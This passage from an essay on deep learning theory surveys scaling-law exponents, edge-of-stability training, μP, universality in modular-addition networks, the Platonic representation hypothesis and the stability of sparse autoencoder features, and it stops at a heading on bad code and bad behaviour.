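3. Statistics from a sample of P tokens contain random noise of about 1/√P. A model can learn to use tokens n places back only if their link with the next token stands out from this noise. The usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2κ)).
4. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, the loss above its limit falls as P^(−γ/(2κ)).

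For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and κ = 0.88. The predicted exponent is

0.325/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185

Doubling the data should therefore let a model look back about 48 per cent further and cut the loss that more data can remove by about 12 per cent. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141, so doubling the data should cut this loss by about 9 per cent. Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style and Llama-style models from scratch on different amounts of text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within error, over most of the range on TinyStories and all of it on WikiText.

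The theory still depends on trained models, because too many sequences of n tokens occur only once for anyone to measure γ by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of a well-trained model at different values of n. Several model designs gave the same value, including two that were not transformers, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

The fourth step is the one most likely to fail. Cagnetta and colleagues checked it for distances of up to 12 tokens and expect it to be false for shallow networks. Their largest training sets allowed models to use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time. In WikiText, the links between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another beyond that, so the exponent might change with more data. The theory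 also covers only models limited by data. It cannot explain every power law, since other researchers have found them in networks trained on data without power-law structure.

### The edge of stability

Scaling laws describe where training ends up. Another regularity concerns how it gets there, and here part of the explanation is simple algebra. Suppose that the loss near its minimum is ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum in some direction and S is the curvature. The slope is Sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

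x(t+1) = x(t) − ηSx(t) = (1 − ηS)x(t)

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1. If the curvature S is positive, this means S must be less than 2/η.

With a curvature of 20 and a learning rate of 0.09, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.8, so training jumps from one side to the other, but after ten steps the distance is about a tenth of what it was. With a learning rate of 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after ten steps the distance is about six times as large. A real loss has different curvatures in different directions, and as the learning rate rises, training first diverges in the direction with the largest curvature, called the sharpness.

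Gradient descent can keep reducing the loss after the sharpness reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network trained on 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose to 200, and the weights then began to swing back and forth with growing amplitude. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped. But the sharpness stopped rising and stayed at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling in the long run despite short-term rises.

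Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in eleven image networks of various designs, a transformer trained on text and several other cases. They also cut the learning rate in the middle of training, which raised the threshold from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and levelled off at the new threshold. Momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step over into the next, also moves the threshold by a calculable amount. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a momentum of 0.9, the usual version raises it from 200 to 380. The sharpness levelled off at the calculated thresholds in the experiments with momentum too.

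### Why the oscillations stop growing

The quadratic formula predicts that the swings will grow without limit, so something beyond it must stop them. A loss with two weights shows what this could be:

L = ½yx²

Here y is both a weight and the curvature in the x direction. The slope with respect to y is ½x², so every swing in x, to either side, pushes y down. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold for y is 20. If y starts at 21 and x at 0.5, the swings grow to about 1.58 over 17 steps. By then y has fallen below 20, and the swings begin to shrink.

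Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, built a general theory on this effect, which one of them had analysed earlier. The swings average out to zero, but their squares do not, so their lasting effect is to push the weights towards lower sharpness. With only one unstable direction, the smoothed path of the weights follows

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

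where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Cohen and colleagues assume that the sharpness stays at 2/η once it gets there, and calculate the σ² that would keep it there. The theory then predicts how large the swings will be and which path the weights will take. Both predictions matched experiments closely on practical networks, and a version for many unstable directions did too.

The derivation is informal, and proofs exist only under restrictive conditions. For instance, *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a rigorous analysis for a simple function constructed for the purpose. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives 2/η differently, from the relation between consecutive steps, and calls it a universal threshold of full-batch gradient descent.

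"Full-batch" means that every step uses all the training examples. Developers almost always use a small random batch for each step instead, and then the sharpness need not settle at a value predictable from the settings, although higher learning rates still lead to lower sharpness. The result also requires the sharpness to reach the threshold, which may not happen if the learning rate is tiny. The sharpness rises less in very wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and with one common type of loss it drops again near the end of training. Nobody has explained why it rises in realistic networks, though there are proofs for networks without nonlinear functions.

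### Carrying a learning rate over to a larger network

Engineers want to tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one, because trying many values on the large one takes too much computation. The output of a network with n units in its last hidden layer is the sum of a_i h_i, where h_i is an activation and a_i is its weight. Gradient descent with learning rate η changes each a_i in proportion to ηh_i, so one step changes the output in proportion to the sum of ηh_i², which is about ηn if the activations have an average square of 1. A learning rate that moves the output by 0.1 in a network with 100 units will move it by 1 in a network with 1,000. Dividing the learning rate for this layer by n removes the difference.

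The Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, extends this reasoning to all the layers. It sets the learning rate to η₀ × width^c, with the power c and the scale of the starting weights chosen so that training neither explodes nor stalls as the width goes to infinity. Only two kinds of limit meet this condition. In one, the hidden activations barely change from their starting values, while in the other they change as the network learns. Useful networks need the second kind, which μP provides.

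Simon and colleagues report that, in transformers with the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as width increased, but under μP it stayed nearly the same. The theory strictly applies only at infinite width, however, and doesn't fully explain μP's success, because the width of a real network is much smaller than the size of its dataset. In practice, μP's usefulness depends on how soon the best learning rate stops changing as width increases. Researchers have some evidence that a few statistics of the weights settle quickly and nearly determine the best learning rate.

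### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

Many theorists treat a real network as an approximation of an infinite one, just as a weather model's grid of points approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. If it is right, using a finite network and finite settings, such as the learning rate, usually makes results worse and helps only by saving time, memory and data. A law derived for the infinite case would then hold approximately for real networks, and more accurately for larger ones.

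According to Simon and colleagues, a general benefit of finite size "that cannot be achieved any other way" would refute the hypothesis. One possible example is the edge of stability, where a large learning rate pushes the weights towards lower sharpness and sometimes improves performance on new data as a result. Infinitely small steps would lose this benefit, but Cohen and colleagues' equation reproduces the path with smooth motion plus a penalty on sharpness, so there is another way to achieve it, at least in principle. A defender could answer almost any example by inventing a suitable penalty, so the hypothesis will be very hard to refute unless someone limits what counts as another way.

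The hypothesis also needs to specify which infinite network real ones approximate. Theorists can take the depth of some networks to infinity in two ways, which differ in how much they scale down each layer's contribution, and the resulting networks learn different solutions. Simon and colleagues do not claim to know which of the two is more important, and they accept that nobody has yet made the hypothesis precise.

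### Which results pass the three tests?

A claimed law needs a stated scope, and it has to predict new cases and the effects of changes. The results do unequally well:

| Result | Scope | New cases | Changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved differences of squared weights | Networks with the right symmetry and infinitely small steps | Follow from the proof | Larger steps break the law slightly | Derived |
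| Sharpness stays near 2/η after reaching it | Full-batch training at a fixed learning rate | Many designs and tasks | It moves to the new threshold when the learning rate changes | Threshold derived, stabilisation derived informally |
| Sharpness rises during training | Not fully known | Most standard networks tried | It rises less in wide or shallow networks | Observed, ceteris paribus |
| Best learning rate carries over under μP | Sufficiently wide networks | Transformers of several widths | The scheme predicts the effect of width | Derived for infinite width, observed for finite width |
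| Exponent for data is γ/(2κ) | Deep networks limited by data | Two collections of text | A new text gives a new predicted exponent | Derived from assumptions, with measured inputs |
| Loss formula with five constants | One design, kind of data and training method | Good within the fitted range, worse far beyond it | A new design or new data may need new constants | Fitted, ceteris paribus |
| Abilities follow the loss | Models with the same training data | Regular trends in a minority of cases | Small changes can alter the trend | Fitted, ceteris paribus |

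The result about 2/η comes closest to a universal law that is also surprising. It applies to a clearly specified set of systems, has no fitted constants and holds under a direct intervention, but developers rarely train networks that way. The loss formula covers the training developers use in practice, but needs five constants from experiments. Hayek would have recognised it as an equation with blanks. Its form may be general even though its constants are not, and Cagnetta and colleagues show how one of them might be derived from the data.

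### Is this deep learning's Kepler stage?

Physicists at Harvard have compared the present state of the subject with astronomy before Newton. As Europa Press reported in May 2026, Alexander Atanasov, one of Simon's co-authors, pointed out that Newton's law of gravity came after scaling laws relating the periods of planets to the sizes of their orbits. On this view, language models have scaling laws but do not yet have a theory that explains them. Atanasov, Cengiz Pehlevan and colleagues looked for parts of such a theory in ridge regression, a method that fits a straight-line relation while penalising large coefficients. They could solve this model exactly even for data with very many variables. They found that the random fluctuations in such data can make learning more stable, because their combined effect reduces to a few parameters, as in coarse-graining in physics. This could help to explain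 why huge networks learn from their data without just memorising them. But ridge regression does not learn new features, so a solution for it is still some way from a theory of language models.

Scaling laws resemble Kepler's laws in that people could use both before they could explain them. But scaling laws are less universal. The exponent in Kepler's law of periods is the same for the planets and for the moons of Jupiter, and only the constant in front differs. In language models the exponent itself varies, from 0.185 for one collection of text to 0.141 for another. The law relating the number of species on an island to its area is a closer match, since its exponent also differs from group to group.

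We also can't infer from a good fit whether anyone will find a deeper theory. Bode's formula fitted the planets known in the 1770s, but no one has derived it from one.

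## Do separately trained networks learn the same things?

Unlike a scaling law, a law about the inside of trained networks requires the same kinds of parts to recur across networks. If each network develops its own parts, researchers may learn nothing about the next model from a complete catalogue of the current one, and will have to start again with every release.

In *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay in the online journal Distill, Chris Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks. The first is that a network's basic units are features, meaning directions in the space of its activations that represent properties of the input. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits. The third, the hypothesis of representational universality, is that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in the early layers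 of many image classifiers, with similar circuits behind them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) call the three claims speculative. They think that if the universality hypothesis is largely true, researchers might draw up a periodic table of circuits and look up the parts of each new model in it. If it is false, spending months working out one model by hand makes less sense.

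Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. In the strong form, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. In the weak form, common principles govern what can arise, but each model implements them somewhat arbitrarily. Snowflakes are universal in the weak sense, since nearly all have six-fold symmetry but their branches differ. Only the strong form would let a researcher who finds a circuit in one network infer that it exists in another.

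### Adding by rotating

The best-studied test is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers usually train small networks on a "clock" with a prime number of hours, such as 59 or 113. Because the mathematics is well understood, they can often work out exactly how a network gets its answers.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer had learned to add by rotating angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock. With 12 hours it works like this:

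1. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, with neighbouring numbers 30° apart. The number 10 lies at 300°, which is the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 lies at 90°, which is (0, 1).
2. It adds the angles by multiplying coordinates. The new horizontal coordinate is cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The new vertical coordinate is sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°.
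3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's point and the new point. The number 1 lies at 30°, so it scores cos 0° = 1, while 0 and 2 each score cos 30° = 0.87.

With one circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next best answer. Networks widen this margin by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. For example, if a second circle puts consecutive numbers 150° apart, the scores from both circles add up to 2 for the right answer and at most 1 for any other.

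### The same sums by another method

The Clock has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. A transformer can do this with attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in the input draws on the others. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and a similar one whose attention was held constant. Both arranged the numbers in circles, but the network with constant attention averaged the two points instead of rotating. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza.

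On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, as is the midpoint between 0 and 1. The midpoint between 5 and 8 is at 195°, which is on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 on the clock has its midpoint on this line, and every other sum has its own line. To find the sum, the network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from the simple nonlinear functions in its layers.

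The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre of the circle, although the sums are 8 and 10, so the midpoint alone doesn't determine the sum. A network that uses this method with one circle should therefore have a smaller gap between its scores for right and wrong answers when the two numbers are nearly opposite. The network with constant attention behaved this way. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in its output scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. Both methods can get every sum right, but the two accounts make different predictions, so an experiment could decide between them.

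Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention from none to full. Networks that used circles learned the Pizza algorithm when attention was weak and the Clock algorithm when it was strong, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Which algorithm a network learns may therefore follow a regular pattern, even if no single algorithm is universal.

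However, most of the networks did not use circles, at least by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. Only 34 per cent of one-layer networks met it, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two, three or four layers. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left analysing these for later.

### Shuffling cards

Chughtai and colleagues looked for a common algorithm across a wider family of tasks. In one task, the network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five cards and has to output the single rearrangement that results from doing one and then the other. In their account, the network converts each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. The Clock is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

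Mathematicians can list the basic sets of matrices that work for any such task, and a network can use any selection of them. The simplest useful set for five cards has a single number for each rearrangement, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Knowing this number narrows the answer to half of the 120 possible rearrangements. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, this set and one other accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores reduced the loss on new examples by 70 per cent, so the rest seems to have been mostly noise.

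Chughtai and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights. The networks drew on the same list of sets, but differed in which sets they learned, how many, and in what order. The researchers consider this compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

Even the weaker conclusion has since come into doubt. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that another team found a different algorithm in networks trained on the same kind of task under identical conditions. This algorithm works with groups of rearrangements that have something in common, such as all those that move a particular card to a particular place. Two careful teams can apparently disagree about which algorithm a small network uses, so it is harder to tell whether two networks use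 the same one.

### A common algorithm or a looser description?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the known solutions to modular addition are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, to add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, start with the ordinary sum, 13. It leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders is 1, so the answer is 1. A network could have some neurons that respond to one remainder and some that respond to the other, and output the number that matches both.

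Grouping numbers by a shared remainder does not work exactly for 59, which is prime, so McCracken and colleagues instead group numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each neuron responds to one of these clusters, and overlapping clusters narrow down the answer. When the numbers are put in a suitable order, neurons from Clock and Pizza networks look much the same. McCracken and colleagues compare this similarity to the way programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

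Any two methods count as the same if the description is vague enough. "The network adds the numbers correctly" covers every solution and explains none of them. The abstract algorithm also loses some detail, because it no longer predicts whether a network will be less confident about opposite numbers. Whether it still explains anything depends on whether it rules anything out.

McCracken and colleagues prove a formula for how many randomly chosen circles are enough to separate the right answer from the others, and it roughly predicts how many circles a trained network will use. On a clock with 59 hours, ten circles give at least an even chance that the right answer will beat every other by more than half its own score. With 5,900 hours, 21 are enough. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hours. When they trained networks on clocks whose sizes ranged over several orders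 of magnitude, the number of circles closely followed a logarithmic curve in Clock networks, Pizza networks and a simpler design without attention.

The redescription therefore seems to be a real discovery, at least for small networks that add. The prediction applies to networks that learn how to represent their inputs or have more than one hidden layer, whereas the simplest networks use every available circle (29 for a clock with 59 hours). The theory also assumes that each neuron's response is a wave with one frequency. The networks that did not arrange their numbers in circles are the obvious place to look for a counterexample.

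### Neurons that recur in language models

Researchers can't analyse a language model as completely as a network that adds numbers, but they can check whether its neurons have counterparts in other models. Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained from different random starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens of text and looked for its closest match in each of the other models. To allow for chance, they also measured how well each neuron matched random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its best matches was more than 0.5 above this baseline.

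Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized model passed, or just over 1 per cent. About 4 per cent passed in a smaller GPT-2, and just over 1 per cent in a model from another family, Pythia. These conditions favoured finding matches, because all the copies had the same design and training data. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but strong universality of single neurons looks false.

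The neurons that do recur are usually easy to interpret. One responds if the previous token contains a comma, another responds to medical text, and another lowers the probability that the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues sorted them into a few families. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which examined five more models, reports that such neurons appear early in training and that over 80 per cent stay universal at later stages. Removing them raised the loss significantly, so the models use them.

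These low percentages do not show that the other 99 per cent of each model is unique, because two networks can contain the same information without having matching neurons. Suppose that one network represents a property with a single neuron, and another spreads it evenly over 100 neurons that otherwise vary independently. Each of the 100 will have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the single neuron. Researchers can instead look for the combination of neurons that represents the property, but the dictionaries of features they extract are not always stable either. Comparing whole representations does not require choosing the units first.

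### Pictures and captions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, despite differences in design, data and objective, and even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's comparison of the things we perceive to shadows of a more perfect reality. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models have fewer ways to differ.

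"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares models by which inputs each one treats as similar. For a picture and its caption, it finds the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counts how many of those captions belong to those pictures. Across 1,024 picture-caption pairs from Wikipedia, better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other.

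The agreement was far from complete. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one typical pair of models. This means a picture and its caption shared between one and two of their ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

### How two measures can disagree

Whether models are converging also depends on how one measures similarity. Suppose one model places six words on a line, with cat at 0, dog at 1, car at 4, truck at 5, flute at 20 and drum at 21. Another model swaps the vehicles and the instruments, with flute at 4, drum at 5, car at 20 and truck at 21. Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so their nearest-neighbour overlap is 100 per cent. But the correlation between the two models' distances, over all fifteen pairs of words, is −0.11.

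The distances between words can also be almost perfectly correlated across two models even when every word has a different nearest neighbour in each. For example, one model might place cat, dog, cow and horse at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line, and car, truck, bus and van at 100, 101, 103 and 104. If a second model swaps dog with cow and truck with bus, every word gets a new nearest neighbour, but the correlation between the two models' pairwise distances is still above 0.999.

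In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger models can look more alike by chance. In wide models, even unrelated representations get a positive score on many global measures, which take all the distances or similarities into account. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the highest-scoring pair. Two models with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, while two with 48 have 2,304.

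Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by matching pictures with the wrong captions at random and measuring how high the scores still were. With the correction, the correlation between a common global measure and how good the language model was fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

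Koepke and colleagues come close to the opposite conclusion. When they searched 15 million pictures instead of 1,024, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours found by vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the smaller set, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because the set contains nothing closer. In the larger set, a vision model might pick out a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When they counted the nearest 1 per cent of the set instead of the nearest ten, the overlap remained stable. They infer that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

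Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the studies disagree largely because they use tests of different strength. Two models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances. Huh and colleagues therefore base a very strong claim on a weak test. Shi and colleagues also dispute the correction by Gröger and colleagues, which changed the correlation between size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85 in one family of language models. When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance instead of picking the best pair, similarity still rose with size after the correction. They consider global convergence an open question.

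They also attribute the drop in overlap on larger sets at least partly to the ten nearest neighbours getting closer as the set grows. This is true, but it does not explain why pairs of models trained on the same kind of data overlap so much more. In the same large sets, two language models or two vision models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. Fine-grained agreement is therefore possible, but vision models and language models do not show it with each other.

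### Newer models

The trend towards greater similarity may depend on the test material. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that similarity to vision models levelled off among models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that it continues for newer models, provided the captions are clean and informative. The two groups agree that vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. If both studies are right, the trend is a ceteris paribus generalisation, with caption quality as one of its conditions.

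Similar representations would matter more if models also used them in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this by finding, for each word, the change in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These changes form patterns in vision and language models that roughly match after a rotation. Rotating a word's change from a text-only model and adding it to the activations for part of an image in a vision-language model changed the object that the second model reported there. This is causal evidence, but the second model had also learned from text, which probably made the transfer easier.

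None of this shows that the models are converging on reality itself. Their training data overlaps, since much of it comes from the internet, and Koepke and colleagues think this is enough to explain why the models agree on broad categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similarity between two representations does not determine what either represents. A better test would use models trained on data with as little in common as possible.

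### What carries over from one network to another

Simon and colleagues cite shared representations as part of their evidence for a theory of deep learning, and compare them with universality in physics. The comparison best fits the weak form of universality. In small networks, researchers can describe a family of solutions and sometimes predict which ones a given design will tend to produce. The logarithmic rule for the number of circles comes closest to a universal law about trained networks, because it has a stated scope and holds for clocks of many sizes, but it covers only one task.

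For language models, the evidence supports rougher generalisations. Koepke and colleagues tested six language models from different families on descriptions of pictures showing the same kind of object. The models agreed closely on which descriptions were most similar, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A finding about which inputs one language model treats as similar will therefore probably apply to another, but a finding about a particular neuron probably won't, unless that neuron is one of the few that recur across models.

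Researchers need to check a circuit in each new network, even if the representations match. Clock and Pizza networks both arrange numbers in circles, and a researcher who compared only those circles would wrongly conclude that the networks work the same way.

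## What does classifying the parts and behaviours of a network explain?

The periodic table of circuits that Gurnee and colleagues hope for would have to do more than name the parts of a network. Jewellers use the name "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but have different chemical compositions. Someone who knows that a stone is jadeite can state its composition and exact density without testing it, but someone who knows only that it is jade can't. A classification of circuits should be judged, like the periodic table and the bird guide, by whether knowing a member's class lets us make such predictions.

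The American philosopher Richard Boyd tried to explain why some classes support predictions. He argued that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because a common cause keeps them together. Biological species are a standard example. Wolves have similar teeth, pregnancy lengths and ways of hunting because they descend from the same ancestors and breed with one another. A wolf that lacks one of these properties is still a wolf, so a kind in Boyd's sense doesn't require a law without exceptions. But the cluster must recur in new cases, and there must be a cause that holds it together.

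### How a sparse autoencoder sorts activations

Single neurons are often poor candidates for natural kinds, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, and their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that they train on the activations of a larger one. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, set out the procedure, which works roughly like this:

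1. Researchers run text through the larger network and record the list of activations h at one layer for each token.
2. The autoencoder gives every feature in its dictionary a score, z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc). The function σ makes most of the scores zero. In the common TopK version, for instance, only the k highest survive.
3. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the surviving scores, ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature.
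4. Training adjusts the weights to make the squared difference between h and ĥ small. Some versions add a penalty for using many features.
5. A person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature was most active and writes a description of it.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activations (3, 4), weighted sums give the three features scores of 3, 4 and 5. If only the highest-scoring feature stays active, the third is kept, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. Rebuilding it from the other two features would take both. Real dictionaries are much larger, and one for GPT-4o has 2.1 million features.

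The result is a classification, since each feature groups the pieces of text that activate it. These groups may be more like jade, which is two different minerals, or jadeite, which is one, depending partly on whether another dictionary would contain the same features.

### Which features turn up again?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if both its encoder and decoder weights scored at least 0.7 with the same partner. About 131,000 features were learned for a layer of Llama 3 8B, and 30 per cent were shared. For a smaller model, Pythia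 160M, 42 per cent of about 33,000 were shared. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no partner in the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite well where it would be active in other text. But the feature it was paired with in the second dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words, and their similarity was 0.10. So a clear description is weak evidence that a feature is a natural kind. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study that got plausible descriptions even from dictionaries for networks with random weights.

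Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features appeared in almost every dictionary and a smaller group appeared in almost none. The features that reappeared were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.18 per cent for the others, and were more likely to respond to phrases and grammatical roles. The others more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them.

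Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. Suppose a model places the months of the year around a circle. One dictionary might divide the circle with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can rebuild every point on the circle from at most two features. But each direction is 60° away from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no feature would count as a match. The circle is real, but how a dictionary divides it into features depends on the random start.

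A dictionary that performs well does not necessarily contain stable classes. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens produced reconstructions nearly as good as the reference's. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of the features closely matched the reference, rising to 29 per cent with 50 million tokens. They prove that more data will eventually make two dictionaries agree, provided that there is a single best dictionary and that training finds it. Boyd's account would lead us to ask whether a single best dictionary exists.

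### Do features split for ever?

A broad feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. If this went on without limit, the classes would depend on how many a researcher asked for. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the splitting has a limit. They assume that a model builds each representation by adding together a few "atomic" features from a very large stock, and work out what dictionaries of different sizes should then contain.

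They answer that a dictionary too small to hold every atom will learn the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. They give the example of someone with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. A single word, "sidewalktree", would save space. But to describe a tree on its own, that person would also need a word like "nosidewalk". The person would then have as many words as someone who knew "tree" and "sidewalk", but would use more of them in each description.

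It follows that many features of small dictionaries should reappear in all larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. A broad feature lost through splitting should also return when the dictionary gets large enough. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features.

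Broad features sometimes disappeared and returned as dictionaries grew. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature detected 96 per cent of the inputs beginning with "ab", along with most others beginning with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature detected only 24 per cent of the "ab" inputs, while a separate "ab" feature detected 87 per cent. At much larger sizes, a good general "a" feature reappeared. This dip in coverage vanished when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once, so much of the splitting may come from how researchers set up the autoencoder.

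| Study | What differed between the dictionaries | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Random start (Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 features) | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Random start (Pythia 160M, about 33,000 features) | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Random start (GPT-2, about 16,000 features) | 75% on average |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million or 500 million tokens (Gemma-2-2B) | 29% |
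| Peng and colleagues | Size, from about 4,000 features upwards (embedding models) | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Training texts (embedding models, about 16,000 features) | 26–59% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the models and the rules for matching differ. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter than most because it also requires the encoder weights to match. They found that larger dictionaries overlap less, which seems to contradict Peng and colleagues. Both findings could be right if the extra features in a large dictionary are mostly rare, because two large dictionaries could then agree on the common features and differ on thousands of others. The evidence so far suggests that common features are reasonable candidates for natural kinds and that many rare ones are not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a dictionary to find rare and dangerous behaviour.

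### From features to a circuit for one prompt

Knowing which features are active doesn't explain how the network gets from the input to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which researchers at Anthropic published in 2025, traces this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one prompt at a time. The researchers first replaced parts of the model with a trained substitute that computes with sparse features instead of neurons. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which active features contributed to which later ones, and removed the unimportant connections.

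For example, when the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. Classifying the features was useful here because someone who knew that one group stood for the state could predict the effect of a swap that nobody had yet tried.

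The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. Each graph also covers only one prompt. It can help with another prompt only if the same features play the same role there, which researchers have to check.

### From bad code to bad behaviour

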